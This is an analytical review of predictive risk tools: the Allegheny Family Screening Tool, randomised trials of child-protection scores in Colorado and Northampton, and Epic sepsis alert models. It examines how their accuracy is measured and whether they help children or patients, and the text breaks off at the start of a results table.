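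For some high and low scores, the software selects a default decision instead of showing the screener the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the current rules in a 2024 review of research. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice and the software selects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the software selects no investigation. Supervisors can override either default, but they must justify in writing any decision not to investigate a high-risk report. For all other reports, the screener sees the score and gets no recommendation.

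An investigator then visits the family without having seen the score. The county may close the matter, offer services or, in severe cases, obtain a court order to remove the child.

### What "accurate" means here

The tool estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal within two years if the county investigates the report. The developers had 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014 but trained and tested the model on only the 45,801 in which the county had investigated, so the selective labels problem arises here too. The AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children. The first version's AUC was about 0.70. The developers originally reported a higher figure because they let some siblings appear in both the training and the test data.

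An AUC of 0.76 means the model ranks families fairly well by how likely the authorities are to take a child from them. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 10 of every 100 reported children are in serious danger, but the authorities remove 8 in the first and 4 in the second. A model perfectly calibrated to removals would predict average risks of 8 and 4 percent. Those figures would understate the danger, especially in the second neighbourhood, but a test against removal records would not reveal the error.

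The department answers that a judge decides whether to remove a child and that parents, children and county all have lawyers, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. The court is a real check, but it only considers families the agency has already investigated. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge as valid the concern that such models may predict how the system responds instead of the underlying risk to the child.

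The score also assumes that an investigation takes place, which is what the screener has to decide. Suppose a parent's addiction puts a child in danger, but the parent would accept treatment if an investigator called. The court would probably not remove the child, so a good model of removal would give the family a low score, even though an investigation would help them a lot.

The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again within two years if the county did not investigate. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. This second target had the right default action, but the developers dropped it in 2018 because it was only weakly linked to serious abuse. A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling. Black families are also most overrepresented at the reporting stage, so a model of future reports tends to reproduce that imbalance.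 Screeners also found the calls that this model scored highly less convincing, and hospital records suggested that it added nothing to the removal model.

Those hospital records are the best evidence that the removal score tracks something outside the child-welfare system. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the county's data to records from the children's hospital that most local families use, and compared high-risk referrals with the rest. An odds ratio above 1 means that children had more hospital visits of that kind after a high-risk referral than after other referrals.

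| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The developers' conclusion that the score identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injury is too strong. They included cancer as a check, since maltreatment does not cause it, but among non-Black children the score's link with cancer was statistically significant and about as large as its link with abusive injury. The cancer estimate is imprecise and may be due to chance, but the score could also reflect something more general, such as how often a family uses this hospital. The links with injury are also weaker for Black children, so the score is less informative about their safety than about other children's.

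### Estimating risk if nobody investigates

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) uses more than 30,000 Allegheny calls to estimate the chance that somebody reports a family again within six months if the county does not investigate. The paper could not use removal as the outcome because the data show it only for families under investigation.

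Past investigations distort the records that such a model learns from. Suppose that in a group of 100 families, 60 would be reported to the hotline again if the county left them alone. The county investigates 90 of the families, which lowers the risk for those 90 to 10 percent, so about 15 of the 100 are reported again. In a second group of 100, only 20 would be reported again if left alone. The county investigates 10 of them, with the risk again falling to 10 percent for those investigated, and about 19 of the 100 are reported again. A model trained on these outcomes would rank the second group as riskier, and a screener who followed it would stop investigating the families whom investigations had helped most.

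Coston and colleagues' remedy is to train the model only on calls that the county did not investigate. In the notation of the first section, with *T* = 1 for an investigation and *T* = 0 for none, they use

$$E[Y(0)\mid X]=E[Y\mid X,\,T=0]$$

In the example, this recovers the true figures of 60 and 20 percent. Like any estimate from ordinary records, it assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that the county left some families of every kind uninvestigated. Analysts can drop cases where an investigation was practically certain. The method also assumes that investigating one family does not change the outcome for another.

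The assumption about unrecorded influences is the weakest, and nobody can test it. If screeners order an investigation because they hear panic in a caller's voice, but don't record the panic, the families they don't investigate will be safer than their records suggest, and the model will underestimate risk. The Allegheny data include the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger, which reduces the problem.

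Testing a model raises the same difficulty as training it, because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families otherwise. Coston and colleagues therefore estimate the missing outcome for each family *i*:

$$\hat{Y}_i(0)=\hat{s}_0(X_i)+\frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\left(Y_i-\hat{s}_0(X_i)\right)$$

Here ŝ₀ is a family's predicted risk without an investigation, and π̂ is the estimated probability that the county investigates a family like it. For an investigated family, the second term is zero, which leaves the prediction. For the others, the formula adds the prediction's error, with more weight the more often the county investigates similar families. If it investigates three in four, the error is multiplied by four, because each uninvestigated family represents itself and three investigated ones. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because its averages are right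 if either ŝ₀ or π̂ is correct.

Coston and colleagues compared an ordinary model, trained on all calls, with their baseline model, trained on uninvestigated calls. Which model did better depended on the test.

| Test data | Better model |
|---|---|
| Observed outcomes of all families | Ordinary |
| Observed outcomes of uninvestigated families | About equal |
| Estimated outcomes of all families without an investigation | Baseline |

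A further check compared both models' scores with staff's later decisions to remove children. If the county investigated the half of calls that the baseline model scored as riskiest, it would investigate 73 percent of the cases that ended in removal. With the ordinary model, it would investigate only about half of them, as it would by choosing calls at random. The baseline model predicted removal with an AUC of 0.62 and the ordinary model with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This is good evidence against the ordinary model, but it assumes that staff tend to remove the children in most danger, so it relies on the agency's judgement, as the county's own score does.

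The county's tool predicts a serious outcome but assumes an investigation. Coston and colleagues' model assumes no investigation, but it predicts another call to the hotline, a target that the county had dropped for good reasons. An ideal score would estimate the risk of serious harm to the child both with and without an investigation, and hospital records would be a natural source of data on that harm.

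The choice of baseline also affects conclusions about fairness. The county had investigated Black families more often, which lowered their observed rate of new reports. The baseline model therefore looked badly calibrated by race when compared with observed outcomes, but it was well calibrated for both Black and white families when compared with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation. The ordinary model underestimated those estimated risks for both groups.

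Standard fairness corrections can hide more need in the group that already gets less help, as Coston and colleagues showed with 100,000 simulated cases. Treatment worked equally well for two groups, but 71 percent of one group received it and only 40 percent of the other. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the model initially predicted an average risk of 0.50 in both groups. After a common correction equalised the groups' error rates on observed outcomes, that average fell to 0.42 in the group that got more treatment and 0.36 in the group that got less. Coston and colleagues did not repeat the exercise on the Allegheny data, where the relevant rates were already similar across races.

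### What staff do with the score

Supervisors have often overridden the tool. Under the first version, they investigated 61 percent of reports with scores that were supposed to make investigation mandatory, 47 percent of those with other high scores, 42 percent of those with medium scores and 31 percent of those with low scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote in 2019 that the defaults had led to "only minimal additional concurrence with the model". One reason was that many of the highest scores belonged to older children whose reports did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff.

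For part of the first year, a technical fault caused the tool to show some screeners wrong scores, which made it possible to test whether such overrides are sensible. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong scores they were shown. Screeners could read the same records as the tool, so they could notice when a score looked odd. However, the fault affected few cases, and most wrong scores were close to the right ones. It is also easier to notice one odd score than a model that consistently scores one kind of family too high.

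Staff can also bypass a score without disagreeing with it. In late 2017, overwhelmed screeners began sorting calls into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. A week or two later, some calls in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, and the department, which had no monitoring in place, says it was lucky to notice it.

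Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded middling scores but considered extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it.

With so much discretion, a large effect on outcomes would be surprising. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with 34,000 from after it. It counted an investigation as accurate if the agency took further action or somebody reported the child again within 60 days, so here too the agency's own action helped define success. This accuracy rose, though part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children.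 The county's investigators could not see the score, so it could not directly influence them to act, which makes the gain more credible. Among children whom the county did not investigate, new reports may have become slightly more common, mainly among those aged 4 to 6, for whom the county had just relaxed a separate rule on home visits. The department said in 2019 that it would consider showing the score to investigative supervisors. That might help them, but the score could then help bring about the removals it predicts.

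A later study by the same researchers shows that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that the share of investigations leading to an open case fell by 20 percent. But the share also fell by 18.4 percent for abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score, so the tool probably contributed little to the drop. New reports of maltreatment, by contrast, became less common where staff used the tool and more common where they did not. This is encouraging, although the later period included the first year of the Covid pandemic and other policies changed alongside the tool.

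### Racial gaps before and after the tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the fullest study of race. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and still work with the county, as they disclose. The study examines 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Introducing the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1 points.

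The effect was largest for scores of 18 to 20, where the gap shrank by 6 points, or about two thirds. For most reports with these scores, the software selects an investigation by default. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the default caused much of the improvement and warn that a score without a default might have different effects. The gap across the whole sample widened again in later years, but the reduction at the highest scores lasted.

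The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. This estimate uses the mandatory abuse investigations as a comparison group and is only marginally significant. Since the tool does not affect removals directly, the change must come from which families the county investigates. The gap could have narrowed because the county removed fewer Black children or because it removed more white children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues' results are consistent with the tool adding more high-risk white families to the investigations.

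To judge whether children were better off, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a false negative whenever the county did not investigate and the child entered foster care within six months, for instance after another report. False negatives fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Investigations without a removal, which they counted as false positives, fell by 4 percent for both groups. Investigating more families would reduce false negatives but tend to raise false positives, so a fall in both suggests that the county got better at choosing which families to investigate. It does not establish that children were safer, because the measure assumes that courts remove only children who are maltreated. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts make mistakes.

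### Objections and current use

According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the American Civil Liberties Union analysed the tool in 2023 and found that it resulted in higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. The department replies that racial gaps were larger before the tool. Both claims can be true, because a gap can shrink without closing. The tool does not use race, but the department accepts that some of its inputs, such as criminal records, correlate with race. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children received a score of 15 or more.

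The reply does not address the point about disability. The mental health and addiction records come from publicly funded services, so a parent who pays privately for therapy does not appear in them, while a poorer parent with the same condition does. The department says using a service does not always raise a score, and that in the first version public benefits lowered it for 45 percent of families. This rules out a simple penalty for seeking help but does not show that the model treats families with and without public records alike.

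Parents, lawyers and social workers who took part in discussion groups in 2022 objected to wider surveillance and said the money would do more good if given directly to families. The department says their concerns appear unjustified and notes that they had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence has little bearing on either objection, since a tool can treat races more equally and still be a poor use of money.

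The county still uses the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another version of the page, with the same title, describes it as the likelihood of "future involvement in child welfare". The second description is closer to what the developers trained the model to predict. A screener who believes the first may think that a low score means a child is safe.

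## Two randomised trials of child-protection scores

Two American trials randomised which cases staff saw a score for, avoiding the weakness of Allegheny's before-and-after comparisons. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) found that injury-related hospital admissions in a Colorado county fell by about a fifth among children whose scores staff could see, although staff did not investigate high-scoring children any more often. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that staff in Northampton County did act on the highest scores, and that people later made fewer reports about the children.

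### The Colorado trial

In the Colorado county, three or four teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports of suspected maltreatment. One worker looks up records while another takes notes, and the whole team must agree on what to do. The teams investigate about 30 percent of reports, compared with about half nationally.

Like Allegheny's score, this one runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal to foster care within two years. A score of 15 corresponds to a 14 percent chance of removal and a score of 20 to 48 percent. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 records from Colorado counties, and its AUC is 0.76. It relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation, so a call about a broken arm and a call about an untidy house produce the same score for the same family. Team members could already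 look up nearly all of the information it uses.

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020. At a household's first report, software randomly assigned its scores to be shown or hidden, and the household kept that status for any later reports. Keeping the same status mattered because children in the trial averaged 2.2 reports each. Grimon and Mills contrast their design with a trial in another agency by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), which randomised by team and day, so families in its comparison group could get a score the next time they were reported. Because of this and disruption from Covid, that trial could not reliably detect effects on children.

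The Colorado sample has 4,681 children. Teams did not have to look at the score, but their notes record it in 73 percent of the cases where it was available. The investigators who visited families did not have the tool. Grimon and Mills compared all children whose scores were available with all children whose scores were hidden, whether or not the team looked. Comparing only the cases where teams looked would have undone the randomisation, because teams chose when to look.

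They measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the developers nor the teams had. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research links to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a medical visit. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits | Average per child, score hidden | Change with score available | p-value |
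|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

The injury result is about 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. All six estimates are in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one visit can count in several rows. Grimon and Mills therefore averaged the six into a harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

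Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results. The weakest result was for a simple count of visits, which fell by 13 percent (p = 0.100). The index fell slightly more, by 0.062 standard deviations, among the 3,431 children who entered in the first year and so had longer hospital records. They had not registered this subsample either, and they sensibly use the full sample for their main results. They also had not registered their most striking result, a 60 percent fall in the share of children in the worst one percent of the index, from about 1.5 to 0.6 percent. Their estimate that the tool saved $1.25 million in public costs, against about $280,000 to build and run it for two years, depends on that fall.

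The randomisation also went wrong in places. A coding error overwrote the status of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded, and an attempted fix later moved 80 children from the hidden group to the shown group. Their checks suggest that these errors do not explain the result. For 11 percent of the children in the shown group, workers tried to see the score while the system was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about as well as those in the hidden group, which provides some reassurance about the result. Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, so parents had probably not just stopped seeking care.

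### How a score can help when nobody follows it

In Colorado, the risk score did not lead staff to investigate more high-scoring children, which is the obvious way for a score to protect children. The overall rate of investigation did not change either. With or without the score, teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones.

The teams may still have chosen well. The score leaves out the new allegation, which largely determines whether the county has legal grounds to investigate. Whatever the family's history, state law requires an investigation after a clear allegation of sexual abuse and rules one out if the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Another visit may also achieve little for a family that has just had one, and the county had investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

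Having the score seems to have changed which children the teams chose among those with the same score. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 children, 100 will get hurt if nobody visits, and the county can visit 300. Without the score, teams reach 30 of the 100, no better than chance. With it, they reach 50, without visiting more high-scoring children. If a visit prevents half of the injuries, 85 children are hurt in the group without the score and 75 in the group with it. Among the 700 children in each group whom nobody visits, 70 are hurt without the score and 50 with it.

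Grimon and Mills rely most on this last comparison. Randomisation should give both groups the same average level of danger at the start, so if the uninvestigated children in one group are healthier, the teams in that group have probably found more of the children in danger. With the score available, the harm index of uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower, just short of significance at the 5 percent level. Data from a separate source also suggest that the teams found more of the children in danger, since investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6 percent when it was hidden.

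Another of their tests is less convincing. They drew a thousand random subsamples and found that overall harm fell by 0.72 for each one-unit fall in harm among uninvestigated children. But uninvestigated children make up 70 percent of the sample, so chance differences in their health would move the overall figure by about 0.7 times as much even if investigations helped nobody.

The score summarises old records, yet it improved judgements about things it leaves out. Grimon and Mills think this is because teams no longer had to piece together a family's history, and could instead consider what the new allegation meant in light of it. With the score available, teams' notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, such as those where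 teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Researchers call this complementarity, meaning that workers and the score each contribute something the other lacks, so using both leads to better decisions than using either alone.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the changes in wording are small. Teams in both groups opened the tool, so opening it cannot be the cause, but Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any number might have prompted workers to think harder about a family's history. Showing some teams a written reminder instead of the score would have tested this.

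The county had limited the information the model used, partly so that workers would remember how much depended on them. A model that also used the new allegation might well have a higher AUC, but workers might defer to it more and think less about the case, so the more accurate model could protect fewer children. No trial has tested this.

### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, because state law requires some investigations and rules out others regardless of risk. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They grouped the children whose scores had stayed hidden according to whether the team investigated them and whether this rule would have required it.

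| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the recorded outcome | Use the recorded outcome, assuming that the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded outcome |

These assumptions favour the rule, which gets credit for every visit it adds and loses nothing for any visit it cancels. Since nobody knows how much a visit helps, Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. Teams with the score did better than the rule for any benefit below one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap in harm between children in foster care and other children. The difference was not statistically significant, however, so the claim in their abstract that complementarity "would outperform algorithmic automation" is too strong.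 But the estimates give a county little reason to expect better results from replacing its teams with the rule.

A milder change would keep the teams but require an investigation for the highest scores, much as Allegheny's software does by default. The benefit seems to depend on whether teams already see the score. When it was hidden, uninvestigated children with a score of 20 had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so requiring investigations might have caught children in serious trouble. The index for such children was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average when the score was available (p = 0.070 for the difference), apparently because teams had found many of these children themselves. The model was the same in both groups, so the county could not have judged from its accuracy whether the requirement was worthwhile.

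Following the rule would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, without reducing harm to them any further. When scores were hidden, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when scores were available. This result is harder to interpret because the sample included only 170 Black children, and one of the groups in the comparison had just 23. Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four gaps, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error.

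### More action on the highest scores

The Northampton trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the usual case records. Baron and colleagues found that access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for lower-risk children. Maltreatment reports about the children then fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

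Most people would expect this route, in which a high score leads to more action. Neither county could have predicted from an AUC which route to expect or how large the effect would be. The type of decision may explain part of the difference. A Colorado team has to judge whether a new allegation meets a legal test, and the family's history is only part of that judgment. A supervisor choosing which cases to examine more closely can act on a high score directly.

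Similar scores can also have very little effect. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they compared how decisions in the two sessions changed when the tool was introduced. This method accounts for any lasting difference between mornings and afternoons, but its results would be misleading if something else had changed in only one of the sessions at the same time.

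Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining families to a less intrusive type of assessment. Decisions on higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were small and faded after the first months. Vaithianathan develops tools of this kind, so a bias against them is unlikely to explain the modest result.

The benefit may also have faded in the Colorado trial. When Grimon and Mills divided the children into four equal groups by date of entry, the first three groups benefited by similar amounts and the last did not benefit. They suggest that the last group had too little time to appear in hospital records, which end in June 2022, three months after the trial did. That is plausible, but teams might also have begun to pay less attention to the score. A county that adopts such a tool based on a 17-month trial should therefore measure its effect again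 later.

### Whether fewer reports mean safer children

The evidence of benefit in Northampton is based on later reports, which depend on somebody noticing a problem and calling the hotline. Services can therefore increase reports while making a child safer, because they bring the family into contact with more professionals, many of whom have a legal duty to report. Foster care can reduce reports, because there is less to report about the parents' home while the child lives somewhere else.

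Suppose that half of 100 high-scoring children would be reported again. If the county moves 20 more of them into foster care and nobody reports those 20 while they are there, about 10 fewer children will have a later report. The drop is the same whether the 20 were in serious danger or just had neighbours who often called the hotline. Counting only children who stayed at home would not fix this, because the score influenced which children stayed.

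In Colorado, the hospital index fell, but later reports fell by only 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Reports from police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5 percent (p = 0.20), and those from school staff rose by 7.6 percent (p = 0.47). Grimon and Mills conclude that the number of later reports is a noisy proxy for children's welfare. Their figures only weakly support this, because the changes in police and school reports could easily be due to chance, and the flat number of reports overall could equally be a reason to doubt the hospital result. Evidence from Allegheny supports their conclusion better, because later reports there were only weakly linked to serious abuse.

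Hospital records are useful because child-protection staff do not create them, but they miss most neglect and any abuse that does not lead to treatment, and they include many ordinary accidents. Foster placement could also distort them if foster parents take children to hospital more readily than the children's parents did. Even so, a fall in serious injuries among all the children in the Northampton trial, wherever they were living, would be much stronger evidence of safety than a fall in reports.

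The two counties also imposed different burdens on families. The Colorado teams carried out no more investigations than before, so the average family faced no extra intrusion. In Northampton, the score led to more children living apart from their parents. Separating a child who was safe at home seriously harms the family, and the number of later reports doesn't measure how often this happened.

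## Sepsis alerts: accuracy and effect on patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection stops its organs working properly. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when sepsis seems likely. Researchers have measured the accuracy of these alerts and, as with the child-protection scores, tested their effect on patients in randomised trials. More accurate models have not reliably improved results for patients, and a trial of 60,000 people found fewer deaths with alerts based on a very simple predictor.

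### From alert to antibiotics

Sepsis is easy to miss early on because signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses. Staff who suspect it should take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics, according to guidelines summarised in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024). Some patients also need fluids or drugs to raise their blood pressure.

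Treating sepsis quickly seems to matter. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research linking each hour of treatment delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. But in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi (2021) warns that early antibiotics always look good in hindsight, and that pressing emergency doctors to act faster can lead to misdiagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics.

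The most widely used American models come from Epic Systems, which makes health-record software. Every 15 minutes, they score each patient from 0 to 100, using data such as vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses. If the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert appears. Somebody then has to notice it and judge whether the patient may have sepsis. If so, a doctor orders antibiotics, a pharmacist prepares them and a nurse gives them. An alert can save time only on steps that staff have not yet taken.

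### Two versions of Epic's model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In an independent validation published in 2021, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases even though it alerted on 18 percent of patients. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

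The alerts also tended to come late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model alerted at some point during about 41 percent of the visits that involved sepsis, but caught only 14.7 percent of cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The model's use of antibiotics as an input was one likely problem, because a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score.

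Version 2 followed in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four American health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of cases.

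| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, counting only predictions made before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

Version 2 did better than the first version at every site. The first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and when it was set to catch the same 60 percent of sepsis cases, 7 to 14 percent of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. Staff would therefore see roughly 3 to 7 false alarms for each correct one with version 2, compared with 6 to 13 with the first version.

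MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The alert thresholds also varied too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three hospitals.

The 60 percent catch rate also leaves out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan this removed 30 percent of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42 percent of the original total. Staff may not need an alert to recognize that someone who arrives with sepsis is very ill, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60 percent of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating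 it.

### Predictions that come too late

The usual accuracy test counts any warning as correct if it comes before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. Under the most common definition, Sepsis-3, this happens when organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. By then, a doctor may have been treating the patient for hours. Suppose a doctor orders blood tests and antibiotics at noon, the results push the model's score over the threshold at two o'clock, and the patient's kidneys begin to fail at four. The accuracy test counts this as a two-hour warning, although the doctor was already treating the patient when the alert appeared.

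To exclude such cases, Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, the median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan. This is good evidence that version 2 does more than repeat what doctors already suspect. The first version performed poorly on the same test.

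Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop. They ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall and did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Doctors often order that test because they are worried, and the model's scores may reflect the same worrying signs or the test result. However, another accuracy measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, improved from 0.24 to 0.38 with the same restriction. The restriction therefore probably changed which patients were being compared, so some of the drop in AUROC may not reflect a loss of predictive skill.

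The AUROC was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, even when all predictions were counted. In more than two thirds of the encounters in the study, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3 percent of these patients had sepsis. A model can get a high overall AUROC by ranking such patients below the seriously ill, which doctors can usually do without help.

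Measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. With the same scores, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so if everyone misses a case, the records show no sepsis and a model's correct alert is counted as a false alarm. Allegheny's removal records have a similar flaw.

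A live alert can make its own prediction appear correct. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may be counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because staff at their four sites saw the alerts. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the new model did not add many cases. But the first version had already been triggering alerts at all four sites, so its effect on those earlier rates is unknown.

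### Counting every alert

Most validations give each patient one result, based on their highest score, but nurses and doctors see a series of alerts and have to decide about each one when it appears. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations both by patient and by prediction in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

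| Method | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| One result per patient | 0.86 | 6 |
| Each prediction judged separately | 0.62 | 24 |

The patient-level method favors the model in two ways. For patients with sepsis, the method uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

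The figure of 0.62 is probably too low for a hospital that has adjusted the model to its own patients, because Tuttle and colleagues tested the unadjusted version. They also averaged hourly results, which removes the easy comparisons between new arrivals and patients who have been in hospital for days. Wong and colleagues also scored each prediction separately and found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within the next 12 hours, but staff there would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in that time.

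Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. A hospital that tested the model without the mute would therefore not be measuring the accuracy of the alerts its staff see.

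### Do alerts speed up treatment?

Tarabichi ran a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems that later tested version 2. The alert came from Epic's model, as ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* also reports. The trial took place in 2019, so it must have used the first version. The last digit of a patient's internal ID determined whether staff saw the alert. If they did, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and a pharmacist received a message. According to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, the pharmacist then helped speed up blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

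The 598 patients in the trial had all triggered the alert. Many did not have sepsis, and about three in ten received no antibiotics.

| | Alert hidden | Alert shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
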